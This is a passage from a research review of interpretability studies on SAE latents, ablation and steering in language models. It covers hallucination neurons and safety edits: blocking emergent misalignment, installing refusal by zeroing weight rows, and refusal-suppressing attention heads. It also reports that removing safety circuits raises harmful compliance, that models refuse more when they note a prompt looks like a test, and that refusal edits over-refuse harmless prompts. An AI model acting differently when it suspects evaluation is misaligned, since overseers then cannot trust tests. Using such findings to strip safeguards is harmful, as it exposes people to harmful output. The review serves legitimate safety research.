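An SAE latent always writes in the same direction, so any change in the direction of its effect must come from the rest of the network. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much later layers alter the effect in Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one latent at a time after layer 12, on up to 64 prompts where it was active. They recorded how the logits changed across the whole vocabulary, then tested whether each latent's changes pointed in a common direction across prompts.

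In all three types of SAE tested, few of the latents involved in recalling a city's country had a consistent direction of effect. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents.

| Type of SAE | Latents active on enough prompts | One direction | One line, in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 0 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 2 |

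The last column counts latents whose effect stays on one line but reverses between prompts. These latents were also rare. Removing a latent usually affected different tokens on different prompts, rather than the same tokens in opposite directions. Between 14 and 36 percent of the latents had effects with some simpler structure, typically spanning several directions.

A latent can still have a stable sign on a particular metric. A logit difference measures only one direction among thousands, and a latent's effect along it could stay positive while the rest varies. The researchers' tests of copying and rule-following show why this can happen. A latent that helps the model copy a word from the prompt should promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Of 239 selections of latents for these tasks and for translation, only three had effects in one direction. Yet removing nine such latents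 together cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing similarly active random latents left it at 93.6 percent on average. The group promoted the right answer, although that answer was a different token each time.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied steering instead of removal. Duan added each latent's write direction at the last token and measured the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting logit changes and their average. A score of 1 means all the changes lie on one line, even if some point in opposite directions. On new texts, average scores for groups of latents were 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

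Sign changes alone cannot explain the low scores in the larger models, because the absolute value ignores sign. The low scores may partly reflect where Duan intervened. One layer remained after the intervention in Pythia-70M, four in GPT-2 small, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. The effect of the same intervention can vary more between texts when it passes through more layers.

### The replacement value

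An attribution score assumes a particular replacement for each component and may not hold for a different one. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested this by measuring every effect directly in ten models of the fruit fly's visual system, each with 604 types of connection between cells. Dhawan replaced the signal through each type in turn with zero, with its average on other videos, or with its value on a contrasting video. The table compares the measured effects with estimates from edge attribution patching. The last column gives the chance that the method ranks one of the twenty most important connection types above a less important one.

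| Replacement assumed by the estimate | Replacement in the experiment | Rank correlation | Chance of ranking an important connection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 93% |
| Zero | Average | 0.13 | 93% |
| Average | Average | 0.87 | 97% |
| Zero | Contrasting video | 0.12 | 94% |
| Contrasting video | Contrasting video | 0.79 | 96% |

Attribution found the important connections regardless of the replacement, but it predicted the order of their signed effects only when it assumed the correct one. This gap also appeared among the connections with the largest effects, so tiny effects do not explain it. When averages were the replacement, assuming the correct replacement raised the rank correlation for those connections from 0.13 to 0.78. A rank correlation does not measure how many signs changed, and a model of fly vision may differ from a language model. But the effects clearly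 depended on the replacement, since on average only five to seven connections were among the top twenty under all three replacements.

In language models, the difference between zero and mean ablation depends on how far average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated selected units both ways in seven models and compared the drops in accuracy on grammar tests. The two methods gave almost identical patterns in five models, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999, but the correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were almost exactly zero in the five models where the methods agreed, but often far from zero in GPT-2. Checking how far a component's average activation is from zero is therefore a quick way to see whether the choice of method is likely to matter.

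*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* mentions another option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss on a given set of prompts. If the metric is the negative of the loss, a component's signed effect on those prompts is therefore never higher under optimal ablation than under zero or mean ablation. Switching to optimal ablation can make a promoting component look like an opposing one, but not the reverse.

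Sometimes the state of the other components matters more than the replacement value. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four kinds of replacement. When they ablated heads after removing the name movers, a backup ranked above another head 94 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 75 percent in the intact model.

### Steering strength

A latent's label may be correct under weak steering but wrong under strong steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer", steered along its write direction, and counted disclaimers in the model's answers to questions about its identity. The state vector they steered had an average length of about 1,577.

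| Size of push | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the latent and amplifying it both reduced disclaimers, so it appears to promote disclaimers if judged by suppression but to oppose them if judged by amplification. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings such as "I ponder on the nature of thought".

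But most of that text was badly degraded. Only 12 of 96 answers at +500 avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text missed this because it tested for repeated words rather than repeated phrases. Another latent's effect also seemed to reverse at +1,000, but 89 percent of the outputs at that strength were word loops or nonsense. Amplifying a third latent raised the measured behaviour from 50 to 99 percent at +500, as expected from its label, and the rate fell only slightly at +1,000.

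Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B. Pushing against a similar latent by 200 reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 6 to 100 percent, while the text remained as varied as usual. Suppressing a disclaimer latent should reduce disclaimers, so the result is consistent with the latent's sign, but the change in voice shows that its label is incomplete. They also screened the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen and found no other coherent switch.

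Reversals at moderate strengths were also uncommon in Guo and colleagues' steering tests. The gradient had the right sign for 753 of 756 latent-task pairs when steering shifted the latent by two of its standard deviations, 739 at five, and 712 at ten.

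## Hallucination neurons, a claim tested three times

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a well-known claim about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. It found that fewer than one in a thousand feed-forward neurons are enough to predict whether a model's answer is false, and that scaling these neurons up made models more willing to accept false premises and harmful requests. Three later studies intervened on neurons chosen in similar ways, but none found that suppressing them reliably improved factual accuracy. A fourth study, on made-up citations, had some success.

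### How Gao and colleagues chose the neurons

The selection has five steps:

1. The researchers asked a model each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those it declined to answer.
2. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as a name, as opposed to filler like "The answer is".
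3. For each neuron j and each token, they computed a contribution score called CETT:

   CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here z_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is its write direction, h is the whole output of the feed-forward block, and the double bars denote a vector's length.
4. They averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else.
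5. They added an L1 penalty, λ Σ|θ_j|, on the classifier's weights θ_j. It drives most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a small set of neurons.

A positive weight means that a larger contribution from the neuron makes the classifier more likely to predict a false answer. In one passage, Gao and colleagues define H-neurons as those with non-zero weights, but they scaled only the neurons with positive weights. They also recommend scaling only these neurons in the instructions for their code, thunlp's *H-Neurons*.

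Keeping only neurons with positive weights makes their correlations with false answers more uniform, but not necessarily their effects. CETT is a ratio of lengths, so it discards the sign of the activation and the direction in which the neuron writes. If z_j is 2, w_j has length 1.5 and h has length 30, the score is 0.1 whether the neuron pushes towards the false answer or away from it. The classifier's weights can also have the wrong sign when neurons are correlated.

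Gao and colleagues used an intervention in the selection only to choose λ, which they set to maximize the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. This favours groups that can be suppressed without reducing the number of correct answers, but it tests each group as a whole.

The method detects hallucinations well. In six models, the classifiers correctly judged 70 to 84 percent of TriviaQA answers, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They mostly worked on questions about invented entities too, although in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy on these was only 43.1 percent, below the 50.6 percent for random neurons. According to the code's instructions, using a penalty that keeps all weights non-zero usually raises accuracy by another 1 to 3 percent, so the small group does not contain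 all the useful information.

### Scaling the neurons and over-compliance

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3. They measured four behaviours that they group together as over-compliance:

| Benchmark | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering a question without correcting its false premise |
| FaithEval | Following false information in the prompt |
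| Sycophancy | Switching from a right answer to a wrong one when the user expresses doubt |
| Jailbreak | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with α. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As α increased, Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, gave in to doubtful users more often at first, then less often.

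The trend is some evidence that the group promotes compliance. If scaling merely damaged the model, suppression and amplification would probably change compliance in the same direction. However, Gao and colleagues report no random-neuron control for these experiments, although they used one for detection.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. But none of the four benchmarks measures the behaviour used to select the neurons, wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions. A group of neurons could increase compliance with false premises without affecting those answers. Gao and colleagues also write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

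### Testing other kinds of questions

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and selected neurons separately for six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities. Within a domain, the classifiers scored a random wrong answer above a random right one 78.3 percent of the time. On other domains, this fell to 56.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

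They also scaled the selected neurons in three of the models, using 200 new questions per domain. The table shows the change in the hallucination rate in the domain used to select the neurons.

| Intervention | Change in hallucination rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Set selected neurons to zero | +0.0019 | 0.316 |
| Triple their activations | −0.0006 | 0.535 |
| Scale random neurons | About 0 | |

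With 3,600 questions across the three models and six domains, the first change is about seven more wrong answers. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.0019, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points. That interval rules out a large average effect, but individual domains could still have large effects that cancel out.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are markers of hallucination but are not sufficient to control it, and suggest that the underlying mechanism is spread over many redundant neurons. A group that mixes neurons with positive and negative weights could produce the same result. They describe the selected neurons as those with non-zero weights and do not say whether they scaled only the positive ones.

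Some classifiers did worse than chance on a new domain. In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier trained on legal questions scored a wrong moral judgement above a right one only 25.6 percent of the time. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. The correlation reversed for the weighted group as a whole, which does not show that any neuron's causal effect reversed. The question format may also matter. The moral questions have two possible answers, and if a model errs mainly by overusing one of them, a classifier that detects that answer can appear to detect errors.

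### Suppression that lowered accuracy

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, whether positive or negative, so their groups may combine neurons that signal false answers with neurons that signal correct ones. They do not report how many neurons had positive weights and how many had negative ones.

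They set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations on 500 questions, with five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 9 | 7 |
| Intact model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

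Cavus and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy under suppression as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal role. The drop is statistically significant in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), but if the neurons caused errors, suppressing them should have raised accuracy and doubling them should have lowered it. Both interventions lowered accuracy, which looks more like general disruption.

The random baselines weaken the result further. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop for the selected neurons. In MedGemma, random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as the 0.9-point drop from suppressing the selected neurons. The significance tests compare the suppressed model with the intact one, so they do not show that the selected neurons differ from random ones. Cavus and colleagues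 do not state the scaling factor used for the random baseline.

Refusals could explain the drop in a way that is consistent with Gao and colleagues' claim. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as an incorrect answer. If the neurons promote compliance, suppressing them could make the model decline more questions, which would lower accuracy even if the model also gave fewer false answers. However, doubling the neurons' activations should then have made the model guess more often and get some of those guesses right, but accuracy fell slightly. Counting false answers and refusals separately would show whether refusals caused the drop.

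The treatment of refusals also affects which neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer, while Cavus and colleagues could label refusals as hallucinations. Some of the neurons Cavus and colleagues selected may therefore detect refusals.

### Choosing among correlated neurons

Cavus and colleagues ran five checks on the selected groups. Several of them concern a known weakness of L1 penalties. Suppose two neurons have identical scores on every response. The classifier's prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights, and a sum of 2 can arise in several ways:

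| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so it favours neither neuron. In real data, the scores differ slightly, and chance variation in the sample can determine which neuron remains. The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight.

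The five checks gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlated partners: does a selected neuron have a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with an unselected one? | Yes for 19 of 22 neurons |
| Bootstrap stability: does the method select the same neurons from resampled data? | Average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Sparse against dense ranking: do the selected neurons also rank highest with an L2 penalty? | 1 of 10, 2 of 8 and 0 of 4 |
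| Control neurons: does suppression have a larger effect than intervening on random neurons? | Unclear in Gemma, no in MedGemma |
| Overlap across datasets: do different question sets give the same neurons? | 4, 1 and 0 neurons in common for the three pairs of datasets |

The overlap in the second row is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average for TriviaQA is 0.47, and two sets of ten with that overlap share about six neurons. Cavus and colleagues regard anything below 0.7 as a warning, though they describe their thresholds as rules of thumb.

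The first three checks show that the method picks a few neurons from larger groups of similar ones. The first check would be more informative with a comparison to randomly chosen neurons, since high correlations may be common throughout the model. In the last check, four shared neurons are far more than we would expect if every neuron were equally likely to be selected, but neurons whose activity varies a lot may be more likely to be selected for any task.

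The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons. All six transfers between datasets scored above chance, including one between two datasets that shared no selected neurons. This is compatible with Vaddi and Vaddi's poor transfer results, because all three datasets here consist of factual questions, while theirs included tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in code.

This instability could change the sign of the group's effect, because correlated neurons can have opposite effects. A classifier trained on slightly different data could replace a promoting neuron with an opposing one and detect false answers just as well. None of the five checks would reveal such a swap, because four examine which neurons the method selects and the other measures the group's total effect. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ablate their most promising neurons individually.

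### Medical answers and made-up citations

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on four sets of medical questions. For detection, they ranked neurons by how well each separates right from wrong answers, regardless of whether its activity rises or falls on wrong ones. The ranking can therefore mix both kinds of neuron. For steering, they chose the neurons with the highest CETT scores, which are also unsigned.

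Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 percent interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, includes zero. Stronger steering did not reliably change accuracy either, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of these tests were too small to show much. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 hallucinated answers, so holding out a fifth of the data leaves about 18 for the test.

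The same study provides strong evidence that many neurons carry information about errors. Classifiers using 500 random neurons from one layer did almost as well as the best classifiers, and careful selection helped mainly when the classifier used fewer than about 50 neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) also found that random sets were competitive when the classifier could use more neurons. But many neurons can carry this information without any of them causing errors, so these results do not show that other neurons take over when a researcher suppresses the selected ones.

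Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had more success with suppression. They prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write academic references from memory and selected neurons separately for errors in each part of a reference. To reduce the instability of L1 selection, they added a small L2 penalty, which tends to keep correlated neurons together, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60 percent of 20 resamples. They then discarded all neurons with negative weights.

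The table shows the accuracy of each part of the reference when they scaled the neurons selected for that part.

| Part of the reference | Intact | Selected neurons set to zero | Selected neurons × 4 | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
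| DOI (a document's permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

For titles and authors, suppression raised accuracy and amplification lowered it, which fits the claim. For years and venues, both interventions lowered accuracy. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

Accuracy fell more under amplification, but this may partly reflect general damage. Quadrupling the title neurons also reduced accuracy to zero for authors and 2.4 percent for DOIs, and Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy for all five parts, by 2 to 8 points. Of the four studies, theirs gives the best evidence that suppressing such a group can reduce factual errors, but that evidence is weak.

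### The explanations that remain

None of these studies reports the signed effect of each selected neuron. The four main explanations for the weak or reversed results predict different effects on a metric that rises with false answers:

| Explanation | Expected effects of individual neurons |
|---|---|
| Mixed signs | Clearly positive for some neurons and clearly negative for others |
| Redundancy | Near zero in the intact model, but positive after the researcher also disables the backups |
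| No causal role | No larger than for random neurons, even with possible backups disabled |
| A different behaviour | Mostly positive for compliance, but near zero or negative for factual errors |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The last fits the contrast between Gao and colleagues' results and the later ones, and Vaddi and Vaddi also suggest it. There is no direct evidence yet for mixed signs among H-neurons, although the selection methods allow them. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues could separate driving attention heads from resisting ones because they measured each head's effect before grouping the heads.

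Work on deception also supports the third explanation. Tiwari and colleagues ablated the SAE latents most closely aligned with their truth probe and, separately, latents that the model also used to answer. The first ablation shifted the probe's reading more but changed the model's answers much less. Neurons that detect hallucination well could likewise be irrelevant to producing it.

Measuring each neuron's effect separately would take little compute for groups as small as those of Cavus and colleagues, but it would need a finer metric than accuracy, such as a difference in log-probability. Suppressing all nine neurons in Gemma changed the net number of correct answers by about 12 in 500, or little more than one per neuron.

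## Safety edits that depend on a group having one direction

Researchers edit selected components to make a model refuse harmful requests, or to stop it from learning harmful behaviour. An edit that treats every component alike, such as setting them all to zero, works best if they all affect the behaviour in the same direction. An edit that gives each component its own target can work on a group with opposing effects, as long as the targets are right. In published edits, researchers assume a common direction, test each component's direction, or build the directions into the edit.

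### Latents that change under harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers looked for its cause inside GPT-4o (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Their method has four steps:

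1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, to see whether this made it misaligned.
4. They adjusted the steering strength for the most promising latents so that at most 10 percent of responses were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment.

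Steering away from these latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in activation is only a correlation, but steering shows experimentally whether each latent raises or lowers misalignment. However, the ranking includes only latents that became more active. If fine-tuning weakens a latent that normally suppresses misalignment, the method never tests that latent by steering.

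In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of each of four open models, one fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers and the other on good answers in the same field, so that changes caused by the field itself would cancel. They ranked the latents that rose in the harmful version separately from those that fell. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while latents for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Amplifying the falling latents in misaligned models reduced misalignment about as much as suppressing the rising ones, which suggests that some of the falling latents oppose it.

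Vetter and colleagues used written descriptions of the latents to choose about 30 candidates per model, and only 20 percent of the candidates made an aligned model misaligned. The size of a latent's activation change did not predict how well steering worked, and success at causing misalignment did not predict success at repairing it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the latents that most strongly caused misalignment did not consistently repair it across fields.

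Some of the candidate latents that seemed to do nothing may reduce misalignment. The aligned models gave misaligned responses at most 0.42 percent of the time, so there was almost no misalignment to reduce. Steering a misaligned model is more informative because its misalignment rate can rise or fall.

### BLOCK-EM: a separate penalty for each direction

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used rising and falling latents to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice while trying to keep it well behaved elsewhere. They selected latents from layer 20 of 32:

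1. They measured how each latent's average activation differed between the original model and a misaligned one. They took the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. They steered both models with each latent. In the original model, they pushed in the direction of the latent's shift, to see whether this induced misalignment. In the misaligned model, they pushed the other way, to see whether this repaired it. They kept the 40 rising and 40 falling latents with the highest sum of the two effects.
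3. They repeated the tests at several strengths, allowing at most 10 percent incoherent responses. They discarded latents that did not both induce and repair misalignment, then kept the 20 that repaired it best.

The two-way test guards against a misleading correlation. A latent might rise during harmful fine-tuning but oppose misalignment. Such a latent would fail both parts of the test, because pushing it up in the original model should not cause misalignment and pushing it down in the misaligned model should make it worse. A latent with a strong effect in one model and the wrong effect in the other could pass step 2, which adds the effects, but not step 3.

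The final set has two parts. The latents in K⁺ rose and promote misalignment, while those in K⁻ fell and oppose it. The selected group is therefore mixed by design, and zeroing all of it would remove some of the model's protection. Instead, fine-tuning minimizes the usual training loss plus λ times a penalty:

L_block = average over tokens of [Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z_k − z_k,base)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z_k,base − z_k)²]

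Here z_k is latent k's activation in the model under training, and z_k,base is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. Each term is zero unless the latent moves in the harmful direction. For a latent with an activation of 0.5 in the original model, the penalty is as follows:

| Latent's label | Activation rises to 0.8 | Activation falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| K⁺ | 0.09 | 0 |
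| K⁻ | 0 | 0.04 |

If a latent that promotes misalignment is wrongly labelled K⁻, the incentive is reversed, because training penalizes decreases in the latent but not increases.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40 percent of responses to held-out prompts were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was 21 percent with λ = 1,000 and 2.8 percent with λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12 percent of responses were incoherent. The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Across six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment was on average 93 percent lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the rate of incoherent responses was 2.72 percentage points higher. The models still learned the narrow task, with a relative drop in performance of 4.14 percent.

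Several comparisons test whether the selection and the labels matter:

| Latents penalized | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| The 20 selected latents, correctly labelled | Large reduction |
| The 20 with the largest activation shifts, no steering tests | Partial reduction |
| 20 random latents | No reduction |
| The 20 selected latents, labels shuffled | Much weaker reduction |
| Only K⁺ or only K⁻ | Weaker reduction |

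The shuffled labels are the best evidence that direction matters, because the latents stay the same. Penalizing only one part of the set also means penalizing fewer latents, which weakens blocking by itself. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of penalized latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. A penalty on movement in either direction would show more directly what an unsigned version of the method loses.

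The paper does not report how many latents failed the causal test, and the narrowing from 500 to 80 to 20 mostly reflects fixed cut-offs. Larger sets that combine shortlists from several searches provide indirect evidence. These sets contain up to 100 latents without the two-way requirement, but with it the largest contain 29 for one combination of shortlists and 42 for another. If those are all the latents that passed, at least 71 failed in the first combination and at least 58 in the second. An inert latent would also fail, so failing does not mean that a latent had the reverse effect.

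Misalignment also returned when training continued. After two passes through the data with λ = 3,000, about 32 percent of responses were misaligned. The penalty had stayed near zero, so the misalignment did not require the blocked latents to move in the harmful direction. Replacing the trained model's layer-20 state with the original model's state for each generated token eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present by that layer. A new search there found more latents, whose average combined effect on inducing and repairing misalignment was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. Training with a larger set of 100 latents, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower but did not prevent its return. An edit with correct labels avoids pushing latents the wrong way but can still miss other routes to the behaviour.

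### Installing refusal by removing rows

The edit in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, which zeroes rows of Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices that favour compliance, takes direction into account in the score itself. Let R_i(x) be the estimated contribution of row i to refusal on prompt x, so a negative value means that the row favours compliance. The score starts from

average over prompts of max(−R_i(x), 0)

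This counts only the contributions that favour compliance. The researchers convert the averages to ranks within each layer and subtract the rank on matched harmless prompts from the rank on harmful ones. They also lower the scores of rows that are necessary for the model to process ordinary text.

This safeguard is incomplete because it takes the maximum before averaging. Suppose a row contributes −2 on half the prompts and +3 on the other half. Its signed average is +0.5, so it supports refusal on balance, but its clipped average is 1 because clipping counts the +3 contributions as zero. Some of the selected rows could therefore work against the edit.

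The group as a whole had the intended effect. Zeroing the selected rows raised refusal to 81 percent on hate prompts and 93 percent on crime prompts. Zeroing random rows in the same layers gave averages of 27 and 26 percent, so the effect depended on which rows were zeroed and not just on which layers they were in.

Yet different sets of rows could install refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* compared the top 1 percent of rows chosen by two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network one layer at a time. Both sets installed refusal, although only 3 to 6 percent of their combined rows were in both. A successful edit is therefore evidence that its rows are sufficient to install refusal, but not that they are the only rows involved.

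The same study shows that a reproducible ranking can still be bad. The researchers ranked rows using 8 texts and again using 128, then zeroed the 30 percent of rows that each method ranked least important. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it should stay low if the ranking is good.

| Ranking, Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
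| Weight size × input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings in the table did by far the most damage. A row with large activations on one sample of text probably has large activations on another, so ranking by activation size gives similar results each time, but it doesn't measure the row's effect on the output. Ranking this way also lowered refusal when the researchers were trying to raise it. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore no evidence that a selected group has the intended effect, or even that it changes the output in the intended direction.

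Installing refusal raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The edits for hate and crime also reduced accuracy on school-level mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the edit needed so many rows that it severely damaged the model's general abilities.

### Heads that suppress refusal

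Removing components that suppress refusal can also make a model safer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found such components in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's internal state. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped at the last few tokens before the answer.

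To find the heads behind the drop, they isolated the vector Δh that each head adds at that point and passed it through the probe:

s = W · Δh + b

W contains the probe's weights and b is a constant. The score is signed, so it separates heads that raise the predicted probability of refusal from heads that lower it. A head that adds nothing scores b, so the dividing line is b rather than 0. This does not affect the ranking, because b is the same for every head.

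A small number of heads had strongly negative scores. Zeroing the most suppressive 3 percent reduced the share of harmful responses to below 10 percent. In a separate measurement, the probe's refusal score more than doubled when the most suppressive 10 percent were zeroed. An unsigned ranking could have grouped these heads with ones that support refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes refusal-supporting heads that attend strongly to the empty reasoning section when a model answers without reasoning. Removing them reduced the refusal signal more than removing random heads did.

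The signed probe score covers only a head's direct effect. The reported ablations remove heads in groups, so a few of the removed heads could have supported refusal. The tests also use harmful prompts, so they cannot show whether the edited models refuse harmless requests more often. Yin and colleagues warn that self-repair can limit the effect of ablation and that removing heads may harm other abilities. They prefer to fine-tune on the 700 training examples where the refusal signal drops most. In two models, this cut the rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 32.0 to 5.0 percent and from 31.2 to 3.0 percent.

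*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also keeps the sign of each head's contribution. For refusals that stem from a lack of knowledge, it measures how each head's output differs between refused and answered prompts along a refusal direction. It then ablates the selected heads and measures how much the model's state changes along the same direction. Such a change is weaker evidence than a change in the refusal rate, because the heads were chosen for writing along that direction.

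### What clipped scores and divergences lose

A method's scoring rule determines whether it can find refusal-suppressing heads. The table shows the signed effect of each of four invented heads on refusal for two prompts. The clipped score sets negative effects to zero before averaging, and the unsigned score averages absolute values.

| Head | Effects on refusal | Signed average | Clipped average | Unsigned average |
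|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +0.8, −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Clipping gives B, which suppresses refusal, the same score as C, which does nothing. It also gives D the same score as A, although D slightly opposes refusal on average. The unsigned score detects B but does not distinguish it from A, and it ranks D first.

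*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced Ships, an unsigned score for finding safety heads. Ships is the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without a head, so it can detect heads that suppress refusal but cannot distinguish them from heads that support safety. It also counts changes unrelated to refusal, such as a different choice of words. Removing more of the top-ranked heads made models comply with more harmful requests, so on balance those heads supported safety.

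*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses KL divergence. It trains an on-off switch for each component to find a small circuit that reproduces the full model's predictions, so the circuit may contain both supporting and suppressing components.

Yu and colleagues' circuit for safety behaviour contained 3.03 percent of the heads and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Removing it raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.8 to 96.9 percent, so the circuit as a whole strongly supports safety, but we can't tell from this how many of its components do. That hardly matters for one of the paper's uses of the circuit, which was to keep its parameters unchanged while fine-tuning a model to be more helpful. The model retained 96.5 percent of its safety. Freezing the circuit preserves both the components that support safety and any that suppress it, so they don't all need to have the same effect.

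### Neurons that affect two behaviours

Even if every component in a group promotes the same behaviour, editing the group can damage a different one. Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test, and when they do, they tend to refuse harmful requests more often. Safety researchers therefore want to suppress this voiced evaluation awareness to see how a model would behave in ordinary use.

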